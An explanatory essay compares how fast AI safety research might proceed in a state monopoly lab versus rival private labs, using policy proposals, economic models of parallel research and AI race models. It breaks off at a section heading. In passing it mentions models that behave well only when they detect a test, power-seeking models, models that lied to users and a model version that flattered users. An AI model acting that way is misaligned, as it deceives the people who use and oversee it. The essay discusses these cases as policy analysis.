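# Would a State Monopoly Lab Slow AI Safety Research Compared with Competing Private Labs?

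## The question and what would count as an answer

Private companies build the most capable AI systems in the United States. Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI each train their own models, compete for customers and staff, and employ people on AI safety research. This research aims to make AI systems behave as intended or to detect when they do not. Since 2024, officials, researchers and commentators have discussed having the government take over some or all of this work. The most far-reaching version is a single national project with no domestic competitors. Critics of that idea often expect a monopoly to slow safety research, while supporters often blame competition for the current neglect of it.

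A state monopoly lab is a government-controlled project with the sole right to train the most capable AI models (frontier models) in a country or alliance. Rival private labs are companies that train frontier models and compete for customers, staff and reputation. Both definitions leave a lot open, much of which could affect research more than who owns the lab.

### Two arrangements, three variables

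A government could create a state monopoly lab without buying any company. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, describes one way to do this but takes no position on whether such a project would be a good idea. The Defense Production Act, a US law, lets the president control the distribution of essential supplies and compel companies to accept national defence contracts. If the government used it to take up the necessary computing hardware, nobody else could train a frontier model. She notes that people dispute how much the Act would allow in practice, especially without approval from Congress or the courts.

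The monopoly could also be narrow or broad. *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), from the research organisation Forethought, sketches a narrow one. The state project would do only safety testing and pre-training, the first and most expensive stage, in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. It would have to share models close to the best with many private companies, which would adjust them further and sell access. Plenty of safety research could then continue outside the government. Under a broad monopoly, the state would reserve all advanced AI research for itself, and outsiders would have to work with older models.

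A single lab could still have several teams. Hastings-Woodhouse recommends a separate team for each safety agenda the project takes up, because nobody yet knows which agendas will produce results. The teams would meet regularly and could merge behind an approach that looked promising. Forethought points out that teams inside one project might also race each other, so a monopoly would not necessarily end rivalry, whether helpful or harmful. The project could also be multinational, as in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026).

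Private labs vary just as widely. They can operate with few rules or, as Forethought also suggests, need a central body's permission to train a significantly more capable model. They can publish their methods or keep them secret. "Plan A", a scenario in *AI 2040* by Larsen, Dean, Halstead and colleagues, is at the open extreme. In it, humanity delays superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) until 2040, makes all AI research public and lets dozens of companies catch up with the frontier.

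| Arrangement | Who owns the labs | Frontier projects | Openness of research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rival private labs, as now | Companies | Several | Mixed |
| State monopoly lab, as people usually picture it | Government | One | Secret |
| Open state monopoly lab | Government | One | Published |
| Nationalised companies, left separate | Government | Several | Secret or published |
| Private monopoly | One company | One | The company decides |
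| Plan A | Companies | Dozens | All public |

The usual comparison is between the top two rows of the table, which differ in ownership, number of projects and openness all at once. If safety research turned out slower in the state lab, the cause might be secrecy, in which case the government could publish more and keep its monopoly. It might be a lack of competing approaches, which a second state lab could remedy. Or it might be government hiring and budgeting, in which case neither change would help much. Forethought concludes that good and bad versions of either arrangement differ from each other more than one project differs from several. That judgement covers the overall risks, including the concentration of power, and the pace of safety research is only a small part of it. But the table gives some reason to expect the same pattern for safety research.

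### The proposals since 2024

In November 2024, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress on relations with China, called for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems at least as good as people at all kinds of mental work. This was the first recommendation in its *2024 Report to Congress*, which all twelve members voted for.

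The original Manhattan Project was a secret government effort to build the atomic bomb, but the specific actions the commission proposed look rather different. Congress would give the executive branch authority and money for multiyear contracts with "leading artificial intelligence, cloud, and data center companies". The secretary of defense would give the AI supply chain a "DX rating", the highest priority class for defence orders, which suppliers must fill ahead of others. Martina and Tong (2024) reported for Reuters that the commission stressed public-private partnerships but gave no specific investment strategy. So the best-known call for an AI Manhattan Project would have paid several companies to race China. Neither action concerns safety research.

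US officials have since compared the Genesis Mission, a programme to speed up science with AI, to the Manhattan Project in urgency and ambition, though it is even less like a monopoly. According to Huxiu's *美国正式启动创世纪计划* (2026), the Department of Energy chose 278 projects in July 2026 from more than 5,000 applications. Universities lead 168, national laboratories 87 and companies 19. *The Manhattan Project Mindset* (Gibbons, 2026) argues that nuclear analogies are steering AI policy off course, and it seems right, at least about the vocabulary.

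In 2026 the debate turned to government ownership. President Trump said on 5 June that the government might take equity stakes in companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie* (Lichtenberg, 2026) compares his position with that of Senator Bernie Sanders, who wanted a 50% stake. Trump had already taken stakes in Intel and IBM, but no legal mechanism existed for the AI plan, according to *Trump eyes public stake in $850bn OpenAI as Sanders wants 50%* (Stan, 2026). By early July OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was suggesting that leading AI companies each give 5% of their equity to US sovereign funds, according to *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government* (Moon, 2026). OpenAI's 5% would have been worth about $42.6 billion.

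Opponents answered quickly. Adam Thierer, in the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), described the demand as one of many calls for political control that follow every major technological revolution. Mike Masnick, in Techdirt's *The Party That Screams About The Evils Of Socialism Wants To Nationalize* (2026), treated the stakes in AI companies as a form of nationalisation and mocked Republicans for supporting it. In September the companies signed a voluntary White House accord on internal controls and outside audits, which Trump described as self-policing (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, 2026).

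A month later, the journalist Spencer Ackerman demanded outright public ownership in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (2026), likening AI to a weapon of mass destruction that oligarchs should not hold. Some readers took this as a call for a bailout, so on 2 November he published *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* (2026), which makes clear that he wants expropriation.

None of these ownership plans would by itself create a state monopoly lab. A 5% stake mostly changes who profits. Even after full confiscation, the government would own several laboratories and would still have to decide whether to merge them and what to let them publish. Those two decisions probably matter more to safety researchers than who owns the labs.

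### What the research consists of

Safety research ranges from training methods to tests for dangerous behaviour. Capability research is meant to make AI systems able to do more. The boundary between them is blurred.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, trains a model to give answers that people prefer. People compare pairs of answers, developers train a second model to predict which answer people prefer, and the original model learns to produce answers that the second model scores highly. The method can make a model less likely to give harmful answers. It also turns a raw text predictor into an assistant that customers will pay for, so a company has reason to develop it even if it cares little about safety.

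Constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, replaces much of the human labelling. A model uses a set of written principles to judge and revise answers, and its judgements then guide further training. Outsiders can criticise the principles if the developer releases them.

Interpretability is the study of what happens inside a neural network when it produces an output. Training sets billions of numbers in the network, and no programmer chooses them individually or knows beforehand what they will do. Researchers look for internal patterns that correspond to concepts or steps in a computation, and they can test a guess by altering a pattern and checking whether the output changes as expected. One hope is to catch a model that behaves well only because it detects a test. Interpretability has a less obvious commercial return than RLHF, so competition could speed up RLHF research and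 do little for interpretability. A single answer about "safety research" would hide that difference.

### Four outcomes that "slower" can refer to

The simplest outcome is the amount of safety research, measured by the people, money and computing time that go into it. Researchers can count these, though the total depends on whether they classify RLHF as safety research, product development or both. The amount is also a poor guide to results. A government could hire a thousand safety researchers and assign them all to one mistaken idea, and Hastings-Woodhouse advises funding separate teams to guard against this risk.

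Speed of discovery is how soon anyone obtains a useful result, including the result that a favoured method fails. More staff, a variety of approaches, and access to models good enough to be worth studying should all help. A monopoly might do well on access, if its safety teams could use all of the government's computing power, but badly on variety.

A discovery then has to spread in enough detail for other people to use it. This matters more when there are more projects. If five companies train frontier models and one keeps a safety method to itself, the other four go without it. In a state monopoly, only the colleagues who train the model need the method, so secrecy does less damage domestically. But it still keeps the method from university researchers who might have found a flaw in it, and from foreign developers, who train their models without it.

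The last outcome is whether a lab uses a safety method before a model that needs it can do harm. This depends heavily on who has the power to delay a training run or a release. Much of what Hastings-Woodhouse proposes concerns this outcome: a board that can block the training of new models, risk thresholds that halt development, and a protected channel for technical staff who disagree with their superiors. None of these measures would produce a new safety technique, yet a lab that had them might be safer than one with twice the research output. A company can also publish excellent work and then leave it out of its next model because a competitor is about to launch.

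### Pace by date and pace against capabilities

Even for a single outcome, "slower" has two meanings. Let *S* be the date when a lab has a working safety method, and *C* the date when its models become dangerous without that method. Pace by date is measured by *S*, and pace relative to capabilities by the margin, *C* − *S*. The numbers below are invented and count years from an arbitrary start.

| Case | Method ready (*S*) | Method needed (*C*) | Margin (*C* − *S*) |
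|---|---|---|---|
| Rival private labs | Year 4 | Year 5 | 1 year |
| State lab that is slow at everything | Year 6 | Year 9 | 3 years |
| State lab that pools all computing power | Year 3 | Year 3 | None |

The slow state lab finds the method two years later than the private labs but has three times the margin, meaning the time left to apply it. The state lab with pooled computing finds the method first but has no time left to apply it. Ranking the three cases by discovery date therefore gives the opposite order from ranking them by margin.

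It is hard to say which of the two state labs is more realistic. According to Forethought, pooled computing power would speed up AI development, while bureaucracy and reduced innovation would slow it down, and the net effect is not obvious.

The margin is harder to use than the table implies, for two reasons. First, other countries have their own *C*. If a foreign project reached the dangerous level in year 5 whatever the state lab did, the slow lab's method would arrive a year too late for that project's models, even if it arrived in time for the lab's own. A large national lead would leave more room to pause, but Forethought warns that centralising could prompt China to speed up, and that pausing might be politically harder for a project founded to beat China. Second, the two dates are linked. Some safety problems show up only in capable models, so holding back capabilities also holds back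 some of the research on those problems, and methods such as RLHF advance both safety and capabilities.

The right measure depends on the harm. The date matters more than the margin for people whom existing models already injure or deceive, but the reverse is true for the danger that future models escape human control.

### No direct test

No government has yet run a state monopoly lab for frontier AI, so nobody can directly compare its safety research with that of rival companies. The evidence comes instead from economic models, experiments in which people play competing developers, the histories of particular safety methods, other sciences, and state laboratories that worked on other technologies. Forethought published its comparison as a rough research note and called the overall effect of centralising very unclear.

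The histories can show which companies and universities produced RLHF or the main interpretability methods, and when, but not how long the same people would have taken in a single lab with more computing power and no competitors.

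## The arguments for rival labs and for a single state lab

Both sides argue mainly from incentives because there is no state monopoly lab to observe. In a comparison written for Forethought in 2024 and updated in March 2025, Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson make a detailed case for keeping several projects rather than one. The comparison's few lines on safety research give the main reasons to think competition could help.

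### Why competition might help

People who worry about competition expect a race to the bottom, in which firms cut safety effort to move faster than their rivals. Hadshar and Davidson describe three incentives that could instead produce a race to the top, in which firms try to outdo one another on safety. A firm gains by scrutinising its competitors' systems, by publishing technical safety work that makes it look more responsible than its competitors, and by selling safer systems, to the extent that customers want safety and can recognise it.

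Scrutiny from rival labs should speed up the discovery of flaws. A competitor's engineers know how such systems work and benefit from finding fault with them, whereas a single project would leave fewer people with both the expertise and the motive to expose malpractice. Hastings-Woodhouse's plan for a centralised project faces the same shortage. She wants the oversight board to include technical experts who are independent of the labs, but notes that the project may already have drafted many or even most of the labs' employees.

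Publishing for reputation mostly affects how far results spread. It gives firms a reason to release work that impresses outsiders, but not work that would help a competitor's product. The incentive to sell safer systems is limited by what customers can see. They notice when a chatbot insults them or invents a reference, but they cannot tell when a model behaves well only because it detects signs of a test.

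When several firms compete, a researcher whose idea one research director rejects can take it to a director at another firm. Researchers also want to publish, so firms that compete for staff have a reason to let them. *The Simple Economics of Research Portfolios* (Dasgupta and Maskin, 1987) describes priority, or being first with a discovery, as the prize that scientists compete for. Scientists usually have to publish to claim it. A monopoly employer could forbid publication and lose fewer people, since they would have nowhere else to work on frontier models.

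Announcing a discovery can spread knowledge even if the method stays secret. Dasgupta and Maskin cite a history of the transistor whose authors thought that perhaps 25 organisations could have built one in the late 1940s just from knowing it was possible. Similarly, a company that advertises a safety advance but keeps the method secret still tells its competitors that the problem has a solution, while a classified state project might not reveal even that.

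Hadshar and Davidson say it is unclear how races to the top and races to the bottom would balance out. Their best guess is only that races to the top would offset races to the bottom to some extent. They lean against a single project because it would concentrate power, not because they expect it to do worse safety research.

### Why one lab might do better

A monopoly has no domestic competitor to beat, and *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) explains why that could help safety research. If racing doubles the speed of AI development, a more capable generation of models replaces each one in half the time, so researchers have half as long to study it or use it as a research assistant. They therefore know less about safety when each new level of capability arrives.

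Suppose a thorough study of a new model takes nine months. Researchers finish three months before the next generation appears if generations last twelve months, but three months after it appears if a race shortens them to six. The race makes safety research lose ground to capabilities, but safety discoveries may not come any later, because the same researchers work the same hours per year at either speed and have better models to work with in the race.

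Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum acknowledge the objection that research on alignment, getting AI systems to act as their designers or users intend, may depend on progress at the frontier. Results from weak models often don't apply to strong ones, and strong models can do some of the research. If safety research sped up exactly in step with capabilities, slowing down would gain nothing.

Part of their answer is a simple model from the philosopher Joe Carlsmith. A developer has a safety range, the highest level of capability it can handle safely, and a capability frontier, the highest level it has reached. It is safe as long as its range stays above its frontier. Much safety research consists of tests and forecasts that show when the frontier is about to overtake the range, which helps little if the developer cannot stop. So research that protects people under one arrangement could achieve almost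 nothing under another. However, the paper is about races between nations, and a state monopoly lab would remove only the domestic race.

Hastings-Woodhouse, too, sees freedom to stop as the main advantage of a single project. Such a project could set one list of risk thresholds without letting a less careful competitor pull ahead. She contrasts this with Anthropic's October 2024 policy, which allowed the company to lower its required safeguards if a less cautious developer was outpacing it. Her proposals draw on semi-structured interviews with experts in AI safety and governance, but she does not report who said what, so readers cannot tell how many of the experts hold a given view.

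Her scheme would also require technical teams to give the board a safety case before each major stage. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe enough to proceed. Nobody yet knows how to write a complete one for models much more advanced than today's, so she expects pauses. Capability work would then have to wait for safety research, and everyone who wanted a better model, including the project's managers, would have a reason to fund that research. This is probably a stronger incentive than a company's wish to look responsible, provided that the board can resist pressure to approve models without proper scrutiny.

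For a similar reason, she proposes that the project cap how much automated research speeds up development. If AIs doing the research made development thirty times faster, people might need thirty times as many hours to review the work. A company with close competitors would find such a cap very hard to keep.

A single lab could also pool resources. It could build one test for a dangerous behaviour instead of five companies each building their own, and its safety staff could examine every frontier model in the country from the inside. Company researchers can do this only with their employer's models. But a merged project would probably train fewer models, so researchers would have fewer chances to check whether a result holds across systems that different people built in different ways.

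The case for pooling staff assumes that researchers would join a state lab. In its 2026 note on an international project, Forethought warns that the very best American researchers might be reluctant to work for a government. It still favours a monopoly, because pausing for even a few months at a time could be hugely valuable when AI is advancing fastest. It proposes training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than would otherwise happen, and accepts that this would bring AGI sooner. Accepting an earlier AGI makes sense only if the project uses its lead to pause. Otherwise, the project would shorten the periods of study that Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum want to lengthen.

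Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, give a reason to doubt that racing would stop under a single state lab. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that wants the ability to halt frontier AI worldwide. They list the ability to impose safeguards centrally as an advantage of a US national project, and racing between companies as a drawback of lightly regulated private development. But they rate the risk of losing control of AI as high in both cases, because the national project they describe would be racing other countries.

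### Whether one good lab can save the rest

A reader of Forethought's post on the forum LessWrong thought it missed an important argument for having fewer projects. The reader compared building an AGI to drawing a ball from an urn that contains safe and unsafe systems. Better alignment research raises the share of safe systems, but more projects mean more draws, even if nobody races. The reader thought one unsafe system could be enough to cause a catastrophe, because destroying humanity is easier than defending it. The reader's preferred policy was a single, tightly controlled project that would use any safe system it drew to raise the share of safe ones before drawing again.

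Hadshar and Davidson replied that more projects also mean more attempts at alignment, so going from one project to two or three might do no harm on balance. Davidson added that a single responsible lab might make the whole field safer, even though a single irresponsible one might endanger it. A responsible lab could find and share an alignment method that keeps working as models improve. It could produce convincing experimental evidence that standard training makes models seek power; he said hardly any such evidence existed at the time. Or it could show that careful development is commercially viable, which would leave other labs without an excuse for being less careful. He argued that closing all but one of the five leading labs at random would make the evidence on power-seeking meaningfully less likely to appear.

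The reader agreed that a shared alignment method would matter, giving it a 75% chance of meaningfully changing the risk of catastrophe if it happened, compared with 30% for the experimental evidence and 20% for good practice. The obstacle was sharing it, because a method that makes a product behave better is valuable intellectual property, and a company that publishes it gives it to its competitors.

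According to the reader, labs had mostly published safety work with no direct use in products, such as interpretability, studies of "model organisms" (models that researchers deliberately give a flaw in order to study it), and research on how weak supervisors could oversee stronger systems. The reader had seen no race to the top at all in the previous year. This was one person's impression, not a count of papers, and the examples could support either side. If companies do publish interpretability research freely, competition has not stopped the spread of the kind of work that the market has least reason to fund.

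Davidson accepted that companies had commercial reasons not to share their alignment methods, though he thought sharing would fit many of their missions. He also thought a lab that solved alignment could help without revealing its method. It could use its aligned system to test whether other systems were aligned, or win customers by proving that its own system was aligned. He said he would rather have five projects, two of which had solved alignment, than one project with a two-in-five chance of solving it.

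In this comparison, five projects would certainly include two safe ones and three unsafe ones, while a single project would have a 40% chance of being safe. The expected share of safe projects is 40% in both cases. If safe labs can rescue the unsafe ones, five projects are better. If one unsafe lab is enough to cause catastrophe, five projects make it certain, while a single project leaves a 40% chance of avoiding it. Davidson expected safe projects to prevail by a large margin for the next few years, but said that this could easily reverse once AI was superhuman and could design weapons able to end the world.

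His comparison also assumes that the single project would be no better at research than any one of the five. That is doubtful if it employs the people who would have worked for the other four. A single lab pursuing five lines of work, each with an independent 40% chance of success, would have a 92% chance of at least one success.

The two also disagreed about whether customers would choose safer AI. The reader compared it to products with environmental and social labels, which seem to change buying habits only slightly, and guessed that fewer than 500 people could check a proof of alignment. Davidson answered that customers benefit personally from an AI that is on their side, and that they could rely on a regulator's judgement.

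Both had changed their views by 2025. Several companies had released capable models that told blatant lies, and customers, including the reader, had switched to them anyway. This made the reader somewhat more confident that companies would sell misaligned models and that people would complain but keep using them. OpenAI's withdrawal of a version of GPT-4o that flattered its users was a small sign that complaints can work. Davidson, the main defender of rival labs in this exchange, agreed. Other conversations had made him more worried about races, though he doubted that a typical government-led project would do much better. He still thought that two projects were probably better than one, but also that two were probably better than six, so he leaned towards fewer labs than the United States has.

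### Parallel research

The claim that more projects mean more attempts has a long history in economics. Nelson (1959) studied it in *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts*, written for the US Air Force at the RAND Corporation, a research institute. He concluded that the case for parallel projects is clearest when the technical advance sought is large, when nobody can tell which approach is best, and when prototypes are cheap compared with the complete system. Alignment fits the first two conditions well. Whether it fits the third depends on the method. An interpretability experiment on a small model is cheap, but testing a new training method on a frontier model may not be.

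Scherer (2011), in *Parallel R&D Paths Revisited*, extends a worked example that Nelson published in 1961. The Air Force wants a new fighter aircraft. A prototype of any design costs $10 million and takes 20 months to build and test. Each design has a 40% chance of being easy to complete, which takes a further $50 million and 20 months. Otherwise it is hard to complete and takes a further $100 million and 50 months. The Air Force can pay for several prototypes at once and then complete an easy one if there is one. The last column of the table adds $1 million for each month until completion, which is Nelson's figure for the cost of delay.

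| Strategy | Expected cost | Expected time | Cost including delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| One prototype | $90.0m | 58.0 months | $148.0m |
| Two at once | $88.0m | 50.8 months | $138.8m |
| Three at once | $90.8m | 46.5 months | $137.3m |
| Four at once | $96.5m | 43.9 months | $140.4m |
| Up to three, one after another | $80.4m | 65.7 months | $146.1m |

A second prototype saves time and money because it raises the chance of finding an easy design from 40% to 64%. A third costs slightly more than it saves in development, but is worth funding if delay also costs money. Nelson concluded that "we should be wary in damning the wastefulness of independent and competitive efforts".

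Scherer added the bottom row. Trying designs one at a time and stopping at the first easy one is the cheapest strategy, but also the slowest. The number of attempts to run at once should therefore rise with the value of an early success and with the likelihood that any single attempt will fail. In one of his calculations, each attempt has a 1% chance of success, and the best plan that runs everything at once makes 108 attempts, which together have a 66% chance of at least one success. Working in stages becomes more attractive when researchers learn from failures. That favours whichever arrangement lets them hear about one another's failures, which companies have little reason to publicise.

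This work supports running many approaches to alignment at once, because most are long shots and one that prevented a catastrophe would be enormously valuable. It does not show that the approaches need separate owners. Scherer says that a market of many firms, a single firm, or a government agency can run parallel projects. In Nelson's example, one government customer pays for all the prototypes.

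### Five approaches to one problem

A numerical example shows the difference between having more approaches and having more labs. Suppose researchers try five approaches to a safety problem, and each has an independent 20% chance of working within a few years. The chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%. If five labs all choose the same approach, and it works either for all of them or for none, the chance of success is only 20%.

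| Arrangement | At least one lab finds a method | Every frontier lab in the country has one |
|---|---|---|
| Five rivals, five approaches, nothing shared | 67% | 0.03% |
| Five rivals, five approaches, each success has a 50% chance of publication | 67% | 41% |
| Five rivals, five approaches, every success published | 67% | 67% |
| Five rivals, one approach | 20% | 20% |
| One lab, five approaches | 67% | 67% |
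| One lab, three approaches | 49% | 49% |
| One lab, one approach | 20% | 20% |

The chance of discovery depends only on how many different approaches labs try, so five rivals with different ideas do no better than one lab that pursues all five. If the rivals all pursue the same idea, they do no better than one lab pursuing that idea.

Ownership matters when every lab needs the discovery. Without sharing, all five rivals have a method only if all five approaches succeed, which has a 0.03% chance (0.2⁵). If they publish, the chance that all five have one rises to 67%. If Davidson is right that one good lab can save the rest, the middle column matters more, and secrecy does limited harm. If the reader with the urn is right, the last column matters more, and rivals who keep their methods secret will almost certainly leave at least one lab without one.

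A state lab could pursue fewer approaches than its rivals and still do better on that measure. With three approaches instead of five, it has a 49% chance of equipping every frontier model in the country. Rivals with all five approaches would have to publish about 63% of their successes to match it. If they published nearly everything, the state lab with three approaches would be clearly worse on both measures.

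A team can fail to make a sound approach work, so the assumption that an approach works for everyone or for no one is too strict. Suppose that each approach has a 40% chance of being sound, and that a team has a 50% chance of making a sound approach work. Each team's chance of success is still 20%, but five teams on the same approach now have a 39% chance of at least one success, because the other four can make up for one team's mistakes. Duplication therefore helps, especially when experiments are hard to get right, but less than variety does, since five teams on different approaches have a 67% chance of at least one success.

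### Whether rivals would choose different approaches

Economists have reasons to think that rivals would be less varied than the example's top three rows assume. Dasgupta and Maskin model two research units that each choose from a range of projects. Similar projects tend to succeed or fail together, and unusual projects cost more. Society benefits only from the better of the two results, while the unit that produces it takes the whole reward. Under fairly general conditions, the units choose projects that are too similar. A unit that moves away from its rival's approach makes it more likely that one will succeed when the other fails. Society gains from that, but part of the gain goes to the rival, and the unit does not take that part into account.

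An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. A standard approach has a 25% chance of working, and works for both labs or for neither. An unusual approach has an independent 12% chance. A lab that succeeds alone wins a prize, and two successful labs split it. If both labs choose the standard approach, the chance of a solution is 25% and each lab can expect 12.5% of the prize. If one lab switches to the unusual approach, the chance of a solution rises to 34%. The rival's expected share rises to 23.5%, but the switching lab's falls to 10.5%, so neither lab switches. A single lab that cared only about finding a solution would run both approaches.

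Competition does not always produce this herding. If the unusual approach had a 15% chance, even a selfish lab would gain by switching to it. Rivals neglect approaches that look distinctly worse than the favourite but are still worth trying as insurance, and much alignment research may fit that description. Dasgupta and Maskin also compare competition with the best possible choice of projects, not with what a real government would choose.

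Their paper also has a result that favors competition. When projects succeed or fail independently, rivals spend more and aim for better expected results than is socially efficient, because they have so much to lose if they don't win. Tandon concludes in *Rivalry and the Excessive Allocation of Resources to Research* that uncertainty justifies some duplication, but that competing firms may duplicate too much and too many may enter the field. "Too much" in these papers means that the extra research costs more than it is worth, not that discoveries come later. Someone who cares only about speed might accept the waste, unless safety researchers are so scarce that every duplicated project leaves another approach with nobody to work on it.

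These results also depend on a commercial prize, which the market offers more clearly for RLHF than for interpretability. Scherer notes that when society gains more from an innovation than its inventor does, the most profitable number of attempts for firms is lower than the number that would be best for society. A race to be first can narrow this gap, but only where there is a commercial prize.

In *Duplicative research, mergers and innovation*, Denicolò and Polo show that a merger may increase innovation by preventing duplicated work. This is more likely when the innovation is valuable, additional spending remains productive, and the firms' projects are highly correlated. Innovation can increase because the merged firm can concentrate its spending instead of dividing it evenly among its research units. In AI safety, however, a lab that concentrates on one unit may also drop the approaches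 that the others were pursuing. In *The road not taken*, Letina treats variety and duplication as separate quantities, and a merger can change both the number of approaches tried and the number of firms trying each one.

The amount of duplicated research varies by field. Clancy's *How common is independent discovery?* describes work by Hill and Stein, who used confidential submissions to a protein database to see when separate teams were working on the same structure. They found multiple independent discoveries for 2.9% of proteins. AI safety probably has more overlap, because biologists have many proteins to choose from, while the frontier labs all face much the same few problems. Counts of shared successes also miss cases where several teams tried the same thing and all failed.

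### Whether one lab would keep five approaches going

A state lab has a good reason to try several approaches. It benefits from a success whichever team achieves it, so it lacks the selfish motive that leads Dasgupta and Maskin's rivals to choose similar projects. It could pursue several approaches at once through the separate teams that Hastings-Woodhouse recommends. There is some evidence that this can work inside one organisation. Nandkumar (2025), in *Redundant R&D Can Spark Breakthrough Innovation*, reports that firms which set different teams to work on the same problem tend to have a better chance of a breakthrough. The wartime atomic bomb programme also used several methods to produce its fissile material.

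But a state lab with a reason to diversify may still not do it. If the research director who chooses the approaches thinks that one has a 40% chance of working and the rest have 5% each, most of the staff will be put on the favourite. If the director is wrong, most of the country's research effort will have gone into the wrong approach. Scherer warns that one organisation's projects may be correlated because it favours certain broad technical approaches. Five teams that share a director, a hiring process and the same models to study could easily share a blind spot as well. Rival companies have this problem too, as they hire from the same universities and from one another, but no single person can decide for all of them.

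Prestige makes a bad choice harder to reverse. The scientists who win the argument for an approach become its managers, and their standing then depends on its success. A dissenter in a market can leave and raise money elsewhere, but in a monopoly they have to persuade the people whose judgement is in question. Under Hastings-Woodhouse's plan, the board, the project's leaders, the safety teams and a geopolitics division would share decisions about which safety agendas to pursue, but all of them would belong to the same project and want it to succeed. Her plan would also allow teams to be merged behind a promising approach, which is sensible when the evidence is good but ends work on the alternatives too early when it is poor.

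Budget pressure has the same effect. If a state lab funds five safety teams, four may well produce nothing, and an auditor or a member of Congress could call that waste even if funding all five was the right decision at the time. Safety teams must also compete with the project's capability teams for computing time. A project founded to beat China might cut its least fashionable safety team first to protect its largest training run. Companies also cut research that may take years to produce results, but a cut at one company leaves the other companies' teams in place.

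Readers of the Forethought post debated nuclear fusion as an example of centralised research. One commenter said that many fusion projects were learning quickly in the 1960s, until a faction that wanted to build ever larger tokamaks, a type of magnetic reactor, won the government funding and kept it for about half a century. The commenter argued that better designs might exist that nobody could pay to look for. Another reader thought it more likely that fusion became centralised because it was hard, and credited the recent boom in private fusion companies to better magnets, electronics and manufacturing. Someone replied with an estimate, based on Wikipedia, that about half of the new companies use 1960s designs other than the tokamak.

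The revival of an old design fits the story of neglected alternatives, but it does not prove that the design would have worked decades earlier. The exchange does not settle what delayed fusion, but it describes a plausible way for a single funder to make its technical bet the only funded approach. The commenter who raised fusion thought that centralising AI would slow capabilities massively. Others took this as an argument for centralising, since it would leave more time for alignment. One of the post's authors called that position reasonable but did not want bureaucracy that slows everything and makes people less competent. A state lab that was slow because it backed one design and ignored the rest would probably do the same in its safety research.

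A government could try to prevent this by guaranteeing several safety teams separate budgets, separate leaders and a fixed share of computing time. It could also pay outside groups to work on approaches the lab had rejected. Hadshar and Davidson point out that market mechanisms and checks on a single project's power would be matters of policy and not of competitive survival, so they would be easier to abandon. The same applies to a rule that protects unpopular research. Rival companies would remain separate without such a rule, but they would need a sharing rule or a strong publication norm to make sure that a method one of them finds reaches the others.

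## Economic models of labs that divide resources between speed and safety

Economists who model AI development mostly ask how a lab divides its money, staff and computing time between getting ahead and staying safe. *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, was the first well-known formal model of this choice. In the model, several teams race to build the first powerful AI, and each decides once how much care to take. Taking more care slows a team down, so the value of finishing first weakens its incentive to be safe. Adding more teams can increase the danger, and so can better information about how capable every team is.

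Economists returned to the problem in 2026 with more detailed models, including one that considers a public AI project. Most of these models support having fewer labs or a common rule. They provide less support for a state monopoly lab than they appear to, because they omit most of what determines how fast researchers make discoveries.

### Why more firms means more speed

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, model firms that each divide scarce resources between speed and safety. Spending on speed raises a firm's chance of reaching AGI first, while spending on safety lowers the chance that AGI causes a catastrophe but delays its arrival. In the model, being first is enormously valuable, but a catastrophe hurts every firm, even one that stayed out of the race.

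Suppose a fixed pool of resources is divided among more firms. A firm that moves a dollar from safety to speed improves its own chance of winning, partly by reducing its rivals' chances, and bears only part of the extra danger. With more rivals, each firm starts with a smaller chance of winning, so it has more to gain from speed and less to lose from a catastrophe. The industry therefore spends more of the pool on speed and less on safety. As a result, AGI tends to arrive sooner and is more likely to be catastrophic.

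A much simpler example, with invented payoffs, shows the same pattern. Together, the firms spend a share *V* of the pool on speed and the rest on safety, and each firm's part of *V* is *v*. The chance that anyone builds AGI is *V*, the chance that a given firm builds it first is *v*, and the chance that the AGI is safe is 1 − *V*. Safe AGI gives the winner a payoff of 100, and unsafe AGI gives every firm −12.5. A firm's expected payoff is therefore 100*v*(1 − *V*) − 12.5*V*². When *n* equal firms each maximise this, *V* = 1/(1.25 + 1/*n*).

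| Firms | Share of the pool spent on speed | Expected payoff for each firm |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 44% | 22.2 |
| 2 | 57% | 8.2 |
| 3 | 63% | 2.8 |
| 4 | 67% | 0 |
| 5 | 69% | −1.7 |

With five firms, everyone expects to lose. But a firm that dropped out would expect to lose at least 3.8, because it would give up its chance to win the prize and still face the danger from the other four.

The critical market size in this example is four firms. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find a similar threshold in their model. Firms expect to gain from achieving AGI when the market is below the threshold, but above it they race even though AGI has a negative expected value. In a summary by UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where two of the three researchers work, Dziuda explains that firms expecting to suffer from a catastrophe anyway "may as well participate". This could explain why some company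 leaders warn about AI while investing billions in it. Firms in this position also have a selfish reason to ask for regulation, since a rule that binds everyone reduces the pressure to sacrifice safety.

Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI forward, but the effect on the risk of catastrophe reverses when the number of firms crosses the threshold. When there are few firms, extra resources can make AGI safer because developers spend some of them on safety. Dziuda therefore suggests limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain, which somewhat favors a single, well-funded lab.

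Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that both consolidation and "cautious public entry" can improve welfare in some environments. Public entry is the closest these models come to a state lab. According to UChicago Harris, a government-sponsored project that put safety ahead of speed could offer a safer route to AGI and encourage private competitors to be more careful.

However, this public project competes with private firms instead of replacing them, and it is cautious by definition. A state monopoly lab would reduce the number of domestic competitors, but it would be cautious only if the government wanted it to be. In the invented example, going from five firms to one cuts spending on speed from 69% to 44% of the pool. Spending on speed falls to 25% only if the single lab also counts a catastrophe as a loss as large as the prize. A government that founded its lab to beat China might instead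 value the prize more.

### Three labs in a takeoff

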